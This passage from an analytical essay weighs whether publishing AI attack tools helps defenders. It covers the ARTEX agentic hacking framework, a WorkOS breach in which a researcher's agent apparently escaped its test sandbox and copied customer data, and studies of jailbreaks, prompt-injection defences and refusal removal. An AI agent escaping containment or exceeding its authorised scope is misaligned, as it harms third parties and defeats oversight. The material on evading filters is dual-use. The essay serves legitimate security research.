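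It is also unclear how much ARTEX contributed. Huntress saw the sign-ins move through customers in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, and took this as a sign of a script working from a list. Such a script doesn't require a language model. Microsoft credited ARTEX with speeding up the group's scanning, password guessing and abuse of application permissions. Storm-0940 had been active since 2021, so it could presumably have attacked ConnectWise without ARTEX, though perhaps more slowly.

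Reports of another group's attacks vary in the same way. CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) put the number of breached targets at about 140. The larger number may include weaker forms of access, and only the figure of nine is clearly defined. A human operator directed Vapor Panda's agents at the important decisions, so the attacks were not fully autonomous.

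Criminals with no known government ties may have gained more from ARTEX. South Korean police arrested seven suspects accused of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The number of victims doesn't show what the suspects could have done without the tool.

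In its 13 November alert, the FBI said ARTEX let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some intruders had gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. It also thought the tool was especially good at exploiting systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, employee apps and old services, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. These were the kinds of systems the bank attacker had entered.

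On 25 November Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet as groups using ARTEX. Microsoft said these included both state-sponsored and financially motivated groups, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), although press reports often treat them all as state hackers. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* describes Storm-3358 as a criminal group, thought to operate from Cambodia, that mainly targets financial institutions in Southeast Asia.

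Salt Typhoon had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by December 2024, well before ARTEX existed, so Bejtlich's uncertainty about why leading groups use public tools applies here too.

### Who runs ARTEX?

Published counts of ARTEX servers measure different things. Check Point found 2,557 systems that were hosting or had hosted an ARTEX control panel, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Censys found 1,465 exposed hosts on 4 November. About 650 of those were in two blocks of identically configured servers, leaving roughly 815 deployments that looked distinct (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

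On 23 November, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that the UK government helps to fund, found more than 4,200 servers across all the agentic frameworks it could identify. ARTEX made up 87% of them, or about 3,650. The total had been under 3,700 a day earlier. The increase of more than 500 may be due more to better detection than to new users, but this cannot be confirmed from the totals alone.

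A scan can show that a server runs ARTEX, but not whom it attacks or whether the targets agreed. The number of servers also doesn't show how many people use the tool, since one gang might run fifty servers while twenty employees of a testing company share one. Censys warned that some of the hosts might belong to legitimate researchers, but TechRadar called all of them malicious.

The scans also miss private installations. ARTEX doesn't need a publicly reachable console, so careful testers and careful criminals would both keep it behind a firewall. Suppose criminals run 600 of the 815 distinct deployments the scans found, and another 3,400 installations are hidden. Criminals would run 24% of all installations if testers ran 3,000 of the hidden ones, and 85% if criminals ran 3,000 of them, but the scan results would be the same.

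Censys looked for signs of misuse and found that 155 of the exposed hosts, or 10.6%, also ran something it classed as a threat, such as Cobalt Strike. The number of malicious hosts could be lower, because penetration testers also use Cobalt Strike and the class included ScopeSentry, a scanner by ARTEX's own developer. It could also be higher, because a criminal could run ARTEX alone or keep other tools elsewhere. Censys also found 32 hosts with open folders of attack tools, which is more worrying, though a professional red team might have similar files.

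Check Point had the closest view of ARTEX in use because ten misconfigured servers had exposed their whole databases, which let its researchers read the operators' instructions and follow the agents' work. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency campaign in which the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further prompts. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but earned the attacker nothing. They sometimes treated a successful reply from a website as proof that they had stolen money.

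In other databases, Check Point found serious compromises, including a supply-chain attack that the agents had identified and carried out themselves. But the ten servers are well under 1% of the live ones, and Check Point could read them only because their operators had been careless. They show how some attackers work but are poor evidence of who uses ARTEX overall.

### The WorkOS breach

WorkOS, an American company that provides a platform for software developers, was the victim of somebody who said they had not meant to attack anyone. An intruder first entered its internal sales application on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use five days later, after the intruder had finished copying the data, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). The copied data included customers' names and contact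 details, and parts of sales and support conversations.

A security researcher then came forward. On 6 November WorkOS said the researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and reached WorkOS. Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* reported that an independent investigation firm had matched the researcher's records of times and requests with the company's logs, so there is good evidence that the researcher's agent was responsible. There is less evidence that it was an accident, because nobody has published how the agent got out or how the researcher had configured the environment. The researcher also said they had deleted the data without sharing it.

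If this account is right, the researcher was trying to follow the GitHub page's request to keep ARTEX away from live systems. CERT's old worry about accidental SATAN scans is more serious with ARTEX, because an agent can go on to exploit a weakness and copy the data. Here it did so on a machine its operator apparently never chose. The old norm of getting the owner's permission depends on the operator controlling where the tool goes.

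WorkOS accepted that its own mistakes had contributed to the incident. The application's API was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers. WorkOS had not limited how much data one client could request, and its monitoring raised no alarm. The company blocked internet access to its internal tools, changed its credentials and began using ARTEX to test its internet-facing systems.

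WorkOS is the clearest named example of a defender using ARTEX, so it counts in favour of publication, but it is rather weak evidence. WorkOS hasn't said what ARTEX found, and a conventional test might well have caught an open interface with a guessable credential. The company also adopted the tool only after someone else had used a copy to take its customers' data, which resembles Bejtlich's second sequence, in which the break-in comes before the repair.

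### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI, a similar framework, had been public on GitHub since late 2025. ThreatBook, a security company that said it had acquired the project in September 2026, withdrew the free version on 26 November. It blamed attackers' growing use of such tools worldwide, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Earlier that month, India's national computer emergency team had warned that a group called Crafty Falcon was using CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX against financial and cryptocurrency companies.

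Besides improving safety, ThreatBook stood to gain commercially from closing the free version, which competed with the enterprise edition it kept selling to verified customers. The company has a similar commercial interest in ARTEX. In October it said ARTEX had begun as a personal project of one of its product managers, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. In November it claimed ownership and began selling ARTEX Pro. Microsoft has not linked ThreatBook to any attacks. Unlike Rapid7 with Metasploit, ThreatBook ended the free version and kept the paid one.

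ThreatBook also warned that copies might appear elsewhere and compromise their users. A drawback of withdrawal is that anyone who downloads an unofficial copy has no publisher to trust. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reported that one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in.

### ARTEX and the four premises

The best argument that ARTEX meets the first two premises, that defenders need working attacks and can get them, is its low price. Check Point found operators running large attacks for a few hundred dollars. An organisation that can't afford a penetration tester might use the same tool to check the old portals and forgotten apps that the FBI warned about. This is a good reason to want such a tool, but there is no public count of organisations that have used ARTEX this way, and four months may be too short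 for one to appear.

Premise 3, that attackers would have equivalent means anyway, is partly true. HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI were already public when ARTEX came out, and Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the hosts that ran ARTEX. If Autumn-27 had published nothing, some attackers would surely have used one of the others. But Shadowserver attributed 87% of the servers it found to ARTEX and only 6% to CyberStrikeAI, which had been available months longer. Users apparently did not see the two as equivalent, unless the publicity after CrowdStrike's report explains the gap. Each framework's developers could excuse a release by pointing to the others, reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to reject.

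How quickly defenders can respond (premise 4) depends on the kind of defence. Google quickly wrote rules to detect ARTEX, and an independent researcher released others for free. Microsoft found that decoy systems reduced the attack traffic reaching real ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that agentic frameworks "trade stealth for speed", so their heavy traffic makes them easier to detect. Attackers can still get past simple rules by varying details such as their network addresses. Defenders' present advantage also depends on how current tools behave, and Google's November report forecast stealthier, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

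Detection rules also help only if someone is watching. No one has reported that ARTEX tried to hide at WorkOS, yet the company took five days to notice it. Repairs can take far longer. GitGuardian found that about 64% of the valid secrets it had discovered on GitHub in 2022 still worked four years later, although changing a leaked password requires no vendor patch or new research. An agent that can find and use such a secret in five minutes will succeed against most of these owners, whatever detection rules other organisations have installed.

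### Can anyone undo a release?

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX within a day of CrowdStrike's report, about as fast as a developer could reasonably respond, but it was too late to recall the code. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people offering it to anyone who wanted it. The security company Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, after the withdrawal, and had counted more than 130 variants by 24 November. The withdrawal may have slowed that growth or, by drawing publicity, increased it, but it clearly did not end the tool's use.

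Both kinds of user still had access to the tool after its withdrawal. The WorkOS breach began 17 days after Autumn-27 removed the code, so an honest researcher was still able to run ARTEX, and WorkOS later adopted it. The withdrawal ended the original developer's updates, which may matter more as defenders learn to detect old versions, but other people maintain forks and sell altered copies.

Withdrawing a tool like ARTEX is therefore quite different from deciding not to publish it. Within a few weeks of publication, or less, enough copies may exist to make withdrawal ineffective, whereas a developer who waits can still publish later. Autumn-27 could have run a private trial to learn how attackers might misuse ARTEX, much as Farmer and Venema gave SATAN to selected experts before releasing it to the public. A trial would not have shown how many criminals wanted the tool, but it might have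 given defenders time to write detection rules before the release.

Every copy of ARTEX still needs a language model, and the providers of hosted models can refuse requests or close accounts. In the ten exposed databases, Check Point saw safeguards intervene only for an operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models. This evidence comes from very few cases, but it suggests that one provider's refusal does little to stop an attacker who can use another provider's model. The attacker in the South Korean bank case also used more than one model, running ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek and asking Claude where to sell the stolen data.

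Closing accounts also has limits. Amazon's decoy sensors recorded a group that used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then used those keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys. The provider can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft, but the account belongs to a victim, and the thieves may already have other keys. Some models that attackers favour are also open-weight, so an operator banned by every provider could run a private copy.

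## What AI attack libraries do for the people who defend models

The hospital that hired a penetration tester could install a patch, and WorkOS could change its credentials. Someone who finds a jailbreak with garak or PyRIT may have no similar fix. Their options depend on whether they provide the model, build a product on it, or develop an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

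Premise 4 of the defender-benefit argument, that defenders fix things faster than attackers do harm, may therefore be true for only some defenders.

### Providers of hosted models

A provider that learns of a new jailbreak can collect examples, generate variations on them, and train the model or a filter to recognise them. Every customer then gets the fix without having to do anything, one of the conditions under which Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to help defenders. However, a defence trained on known attacks may not stop new ones.

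Some research suggests that training models on known attacks can help them resist new ones. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched logs of real chatbot conversations for tricks users had tried and sorted them into about 5,700 groups. They combined the tricks into new attacks and built a training set of 262,000 requests and responses. They included harmless requests that looked like attacks so that models would not learn to refuse everything unusual. Models trained on this set got better at refusing harmful requests, both plain and disguised, with little loss of general ability. But the tricks came from conversation logs, not attack libraries, and a large provider has many more logs of its own.

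In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each type of jailbreak, had a language model write many similar ones, and trained a filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of a set of attacks that differed from those it had adapted to by a factor of more than 15. This is the best experimental support for the idea that publishing one attack can help a provider block a whole family of them. However, the attackers in the experiment did not change their methods in response to the filter.

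There are also signs that providers have patched published attacks. Chao and colleagues released prompts from GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request. GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models then fell to about 5%, which they thought was probably due to safety patches. They had earlier measured 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, so nearly all of the fall must have been on GPT-3.5. They also tried the most popular template from Jailbreak Chat, which worked for 90% of their harmful goals on Vicuna, an open-weight model that rarely refuses anything, and for none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspected another patch, but the template also failed every time on Llama 2, so ordinary safety training might explain the result.

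*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained filters on synthetic examples, some of which it had rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% of the attacks succeeded against a model without the filters and 4.4% succeeded against the same model with them. Anthropic tested its own product with prompts it had generated, so a determined outsider might have succeeded more often.

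Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested defences as such an outsider would. They objected that researchers usually tested a defence with a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attack not adapted to it. They chose 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and picked the method they thought most likely to beat each one. Three of their methods were automated and revised their attacks according to how the target responded. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring software.

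The table sorts the 12 defences by who could apply them to a hosted model.

| Defence | Who could apply it | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | The provider | 100% success against Circuit Breakers, success in every case tested against StruQ, 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| Extra instructions in the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | The provider or its customer | Above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 96% to 98% against RPO |
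| A separate filter (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | The provider or its customer | 71% against PIGuard, above 90% against the others |
| A hidden check for tampering (Data Sentinel, MELON) | The provider or its customer | Success in every case against Data Sentinel, 76% against MELON, rising to 95% when the attacker knew its design |

The results on training matter most to providers. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that a standard set of prompt injections succeeded against it only 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96% in the same test environment. They compared the failure to earlier work on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of manipulated pictures soon failed against new ones. In that field, training made models truly robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the model during training, and only against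 the kinds of attack they had generated.

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) set 510 harmful requests as standard goals for attacks and introduced a way to train a language model against a pool of attack strings that were refined as the model changed. The resulting model gave in to GCG and its variants about a quarter as often as the next most resistant model. Later in 2024, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion) reported that a different attack had beaten the model on every request tried. The model had learned to resist little beyond the kind of attack used in its training.

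This history suggests that software for generating attacks is more useful to a provider than a collection of old prompts. A provider can run the software against each new version of its model, whereas an old prompt is mainly useful for confirming that an old hole is still closed. HarmBench's comparison also found that no attack worked on every model, no model resisted every attack, and larger models were not generally more resistant, which developers could not easily have learned alone.

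Defences for hosted models have improved since then. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested a large collection of jailbreaks on the filters that Anthropic, their employer, uses to protect its strongest models. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got a harmful biology request past the filters, but one recent automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded them 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The test used only 25 requests, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference between this attack and most of the others is far too large to be chance. Anthropic's filters stop most people who reuse a known attack, but can still fail against someone with the skill and patience to develop a new one.

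The adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' experiments had large amounts of computing power, and some could see how confident a filter was in its verdict. The team tested whether anyone could break each defence, but did not study how much it would cost. Most people who misuse a chatbot have neither the computing power nor the patience for such attacks. A provider that trains its model on published prompts probably protects itself against people who paste those prompts into its chatbot, who may well outnumber the expert attackers.

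However, part of this benefit is only protection from the publication itself. If nobody had posted the Jailbreak Chat template, fewer people would have used it and OpenAI would have had less need to block it. Publishing an attack is a net gain only if the provider learns something from it that stops attacks people would have made anyway. *Rapid Response* gives some reason to expect this for close variations of the published attack, but *The Attacker Moves Second* gives little reason to expect it for new kinds of attack.

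Providers can also get attacks without anyone publishing them. Zhu and colleagues drew 28 jailbreaks from several sources, only one of which was the academic literature. Most came from people whom Anthropic rewards for reporting flaws privately and from specialists at the British and American government institutes that test AI models. These people had been attacking filters in actual use, whereas academics often attack models that have no filters. Public attack libraries may therefore be more useful to a smaller provider that has no reward scheme or government testers.

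### Companies that build on someone else's model

Suppose the hospital plans to launch a chatbot that answers patients' questions and books appointments. Before the launch, the hospital asks the software company that built the chatbot on a hosted model for a security test.

The company can run garak against the chatbot itself, not just the underlying model, so that the test also covers the company's instructions and filters. Garak usually sends each attack several times, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. PyRIT is more useful for a goal specific to this product, such as getting the chatbot to reveal another patient's appointment time. After changing the chatbot, the company can run the same test again, much as the penetration tester reran her exploit after the hospital installed the fix.

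The company can rewrite its instructions to the model, filter what goes in and comes out, restrict which documents and databases the chatbot reads, or switch to another model. It can't change the model's training or stop the provider from updating the model. If garak shows that the model will write a phishing email when a user disguises the request, the company can add a filter to its own product, but the same trick will work in every other product built on that model until the provider acts. A provider's update might also remove the weakness without anyone telling the company, or bring back one the company thought it had fixed.

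Reading the results takes effort. The best automated judge in the JailbreakBench comparison missed 5.5% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless ones. If a run produces 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, this judge would flag about 47 harmful responses and about 110 harmless ones, so an employee would have to read 157 responses to find the 47. The judge that looked for set phrases wrongly flagged 64% of harmless responses. Maple and colleagues also found that the language models they used as judges tended to call safe responses unsafe. A large team can sort through these false alarms, but a small company may give up or start ignoring the reports.

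Passing a test of fixed attacks can be more dangerous than failing it, because it can give defenders false confidence. On a standard set of prompt injections, attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Both defences add to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When Nasr and colleagues used a search method that adapted to the defences, it succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The same kinds of attack worked with or without the added instructions. A company that runs a library of fixed attacks, adds a paragraph to its instructions and then passes the test may still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

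Filters do somewhat better. PIGuard withstood 29% of adaptive attacks, though it and similar filters also block some innocent messages. Nasr and colleagues concluded that filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers, but that adding more of them does not solve the problem. This puts the company in much the same position as a business with ordinary anti-virus software.

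Garak and PyRIT are most valuable to the company when they reveal a problem in the design of its own system. For example, a patient might upload a letter containing hidden instructions that make the chatbot display other people's appointments. The company cannot train the model to ignore every such instruction, but it can limit the chatbot's connection to the appointments system so that it returns only the logged-in patient's records. The hidden instructions may still confuse the model, but they can no longer expose anyone else's records, however the attacker words them, because ordinary software enforces the restriction.

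Some researchers have tried to extend this approach to whole assistants. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans its steps from the user's request before the assistant reads any outside text. An email or web page can then supply information for a step but can't add a new one. Several of the same researchers worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, and together the two papers suggest fairly clearly that a company should use attack tools to find out what a confused model could do with its permissions, then remove the permissions it doesn't need.

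The argument that attack libraries help defenders is fairly strong here, because the company can fix what it finds and has no access to the provider's private tests. With free libraries, it doesn't have to write attacks or hire someone who can. But the company benefits largely from learning that some attack works, and an old attack would teach it the same thing about the appointments system as the newest one. It therefore has less need than the provider for people to publish attacks as soon as they invent them.

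### Open-weight models without refusals

The developer of an open-weight model can apply what it learns from published jailbreaks only to its next release. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, both as written and rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The rewriting raised the overall share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer, which are the easiest to run privately, the share rose by about 21 percentage points. If the average weighted each system equally, the five larger systems must have shown almost no overall rise. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

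Developers may have trained the larger systems to resist known attacks, which would be a benefit of publication. Maple and colleagues also suggested that a model might have misunderstood the disguised requests, that the automated judges might have erred, or that a model might have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, harmless or not. They tested only eight systems, with single messages rather than long conversations, so the difference between small and large systems may not hold up.

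This training makes no difference to someone who uses a tool to remove a model's refusals and does not want them restored. The claimed benefit of publishing such a tool is therefore that developers and governments can measure how much dangerous help a model could give without its safeguards, and can consider this before anyone releases the next model.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit case for this benefit. The paper presents software from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, that removes a model's refusals and compares the altered model with the original on how accurately it answers questions, how often it complies with dangerous requests, and whether its writing is still coherent.

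The comparison needs the first two measurements together. A model that agrees to help but knows nothing is not much use to a criminal, and neither is a knowledgeable model that always refuses. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy comes from a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and the compliance rate from a set of dangerous biology requests. A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, and the safety gap is the altered model's score minus the original's. For example, suppose that a small model answers 45% of the questions correctly and a large one 75%, and that both comply with 10% of the requests before the alteration and 90% after it. The small model's score rises from 0.045 to 0.405, a gap of 0.36. The large model's rises from 0.075 to 0.675, a gap of 0.60,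 although both models refused equally often before the alteration.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models knew more, and the altered versions complied far more often than the originals, so the gap widened with size. A developer that reports only its model's refusal rate would miss this, because two open-weight models with the same rate can differ greatly in how much they would help someone who had removed the refusals.

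The number is only a rough guide to danger. Each question has four answers, so a model that guessed every time would be about 25% accurate. If it also complied with every request, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. The accuracy and compliance figures also come from different sets of prompts, and answering a multiple-choice question correctly is easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are small and that they included only two ways of removing refusals. A more thorough attacker might find a larger gap.

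Measurement may not require a public tool. A developer can make a version of its own model that does not refuse, and Zhu and colleagues used such a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in one experiment. The better argument for a public tool is that outsiders need not take the developer's word for the result. A government deciding how to regulate open-weight models, or a university comparing several of them, could run the same test on each. A toolkit available only on request would work just as well for this, but others could not easily check the results.

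Dombrowski and colleagues also hope that a standard attack will encourage better safeguards. They say AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, did this in that field. Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that survive changes to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data, so that the model never learned material it would otherwise have had to refuse to discuss. Their models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of such text, but they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

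*Deep Ignorance* shows that developers can act on evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but not that they needed Heretic to get that evidence. Researchers already knew that modest further training could undo refusals, and they could test a safeguard with their own software. The measurement argument suits a package like the Safety Gap Toolkit, which reports what a model can do after it has been altered, much better than a program whose stated purpose is to remove censorship. But someone who wants only the altered model can still run the first part of the toolkit and ignore the rest.

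### When a jailbreak spoils the answer

All these tests can exaggerate the danger of a jailbreak that gets an answer but lowers its quality. Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a role, write in code or follow a long list of odd instructions, which may interfere with answering the question.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives a way to measure this loss. Researchers can't easily score answers about weapons, so they took questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and set up a model to refuse them. Then they jailbroke the model and checked the answers it gave. They defined the jailbreak tax as

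JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil,

where BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before they made it refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions for which the jailbreak worked. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of the questions right. A jailbreak makes it answer 90 of 100 questions, and 54 of the 90 answers are correct, so JailUtil is 60%. The tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. Leaving out the ten refusals keeps the measure of how good the answers are separate from the measure of how often the jailbreak works. In some of the mathematics tests, the tax reached 92%.

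A high jailbreak tax, meaning a large loss of accuracy in a jailbroken model's answers, reduces both the harm and the defensive benefit of publishing an attack. Criminals gain little from muddled or false answers. But testers who count every answer as a successful attack will report weaknesses that hardly matter, and developers may spend time on those while missing attacks that extract accurate information. Maple and colleagues tried to reduce this error by separately scoring whether a response presents harmful conduct as legitimate and whether it would help someone carry it out.

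Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of scientific questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%, and with a jailbreak it still scored higher on every set of questions than the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

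Most of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and the weaker models often failed to decode it, so they never got to answering the question. Stronger models decode it and have capacity left for the problem. The jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, performance fell by 21.8% on a set of difficult graduate-level science questions and by 12.0% on a set that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a multi-step task, a few of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average, so long and complicated crimes may still be harder to commit with a jailbroken model than one would expect from the headline figures.

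Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got past Anthropic's filters, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to assume that jailbreaks will make a powerful model's answers worse when arguing that it is safe to release. The same advice applies to people who publish jailbreaks. A prompt that got poor answers from a model in 2024 will do more harm, unchanged, if it still works on a better model.

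### Why JailbreakBench published its attacks

The JailbreakBench team published stored attack prompts because they thought it would do little harm and some good. The code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, and most of the information they were asking models for was available through search engines. They also expected developers to be able to train models on the prompts. Robey, one of the benchmark's lead developers, added in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), that known threats are easier to defend against than secret ones.

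The code was already public, but how much work a finished prompt saves depends on the attack. Robey reported that PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises prompts to jailbreak another, took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a prompt that worked on Vicuna. GCG took 1.8 hours on specialised hardware. A stored PAIR prompt therefore saves an attacker almost nothing, while a stored GCG prompt can save someone from needing equipment they may not have. Either kind also helps people who can copy text but can't run code, which was CERT's worry about SATAN.

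Stored prompts can also work on models other than the one they were written for. When Robey tried prompts that PAIR had found for GPT-4 on other models, 65% worked on GPT-3.5, 44% on Google's Gemini, and none on Anthropic's Claude 2. This makes a public store more useful to attackers, and also to model owners who want to check quickly whether their model shares a known weakness.

Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the excuse that someone else is about to publish, but JailbreakBench had a stronger case because others had already published attack code. However, the team also invited researchers to add prompts from new attacks to its collection. Old code being public doesn't justify adding a new attack, so each contributor has to weigh that decision separately.

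The argument about search engines fits the benchmark's 100 goals better than it fits the jailbreaks. A person can learn how to write a phishing email without a chatbot. But some jailbreaks, including those from Jailbreak Chat as Robey described them, are templates into which a user can put any request. Publishing such a template may help someone get answers that a search would not provide. This mattered less in 2024, when models knew less. Zhu and colleagues tested the Claude models on graduate-level questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, and a jailbroken Opus 4.6 could still answer many of them.

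Developers can train on the stored prompts, and *WildTeaming* and *Rapid Response* suggest that this would help somewhat. But Chao and colleagues sent the prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them, so the providers best able to use them did not need the public release. The release mainly helped smaller developers and academics.

Two months after a preliminary release of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues listed nine papers that had used some part of it, besides the work of Google's Gemini 1.5 team. Two used the stored attacks, one used the instructions for the judge, and the other six used the list of harmful and harmless goals. This is a small and early sample, but most of these researchers could have done the same work if JailbreakBench had published the goals and kept the attacks private, much as MLCommons later withheld its prompts.

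Robey's argument about known threats holds for a particular threat, since OpenAI can block a template once it has seen it, and a company can check whether a well-known trick works on its chatbot. But the experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second* show that knowing the old attacks well and stopping nearly all of them made the developers of the defences too confident about attacks they had not seen. Private reports, like those Anthropic pays for, also let a provider learn about a threat without making it public.

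Nasr and colleagues gave a different reason for publishing their own, stronger methods. They accepted that people could misuse them, but argued that without capable public tests, researchers and companies would keep building defences that only appear to work. Their results support this argument better than the JailbreakBench results support training on stored prompts. Before they published, a company shopping for a filter could have read that attackers almost never got past it. Their results gave such a company reason to doubt those claims and to limit what its chatbot could do if the filter failed.

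## Whether the argument survives when most users are not defenders

A company that tests a filter before buying it is clearly a defender. Many of the other people who download a jailbreak library may be curious, bored, writing a novel or planning a fraud. The argument that publication benefits defenders depends on the people who use the library to fix something, and they could be a small minority.

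Nobody seems to have counted how many users of any AI attack library are defenders. The claim that most are not is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one, and the opposite claim has no better support. The ARTEX server counts left the same gap, because they recorded how many machines ran that tool but not why.

### Who writes and uses jailbreaks

Researchers know more about people who write jailbreaks by hand than about people who run toolkits. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included a penetration tester, several research scientists, an artist and a cannabis farm's inventory manager. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for enjoyment.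 Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly, and some hoped to find work or attract attention on social media.

None of the people Inie and colleagues studied said they wanted to do harm. But the study included only people who shared their attacks openly, and Inie and colleagues acknowledged that these people were unlikely to tell them about crimes. A fraudster who copies prompts and never posts any would not have been in the sample.

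The interviews also show hobbyists helping defenders. One professional red teamer said their team had begun with an academic framework but, when it moved on to chatbots, went back to trying what people on Twitter were trying. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts to test models. Some wrote their own prompts, while others adapted existing collections or drew on conversations between people and models. Some defenders therefore do benefit from published attacks, but a study that recruits only practitioners can't show what share of users are defenders.

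Communities that trade jailbreaks are larger and harder to interpret. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and several websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts in the data had posted jailbreaks there. The other members may have copied prompts for any purpose, or only read them.

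Shen and colleagues called the 803 accounts adversarial based on their posts, without knowing the users' motives. At the time, OpenAI prohibited a range of uses, including legal opinions and political lobbying as well as malware. A tenant who wanted a direct answer about an eviction might have used the same jailbreak as someone writing a virus.

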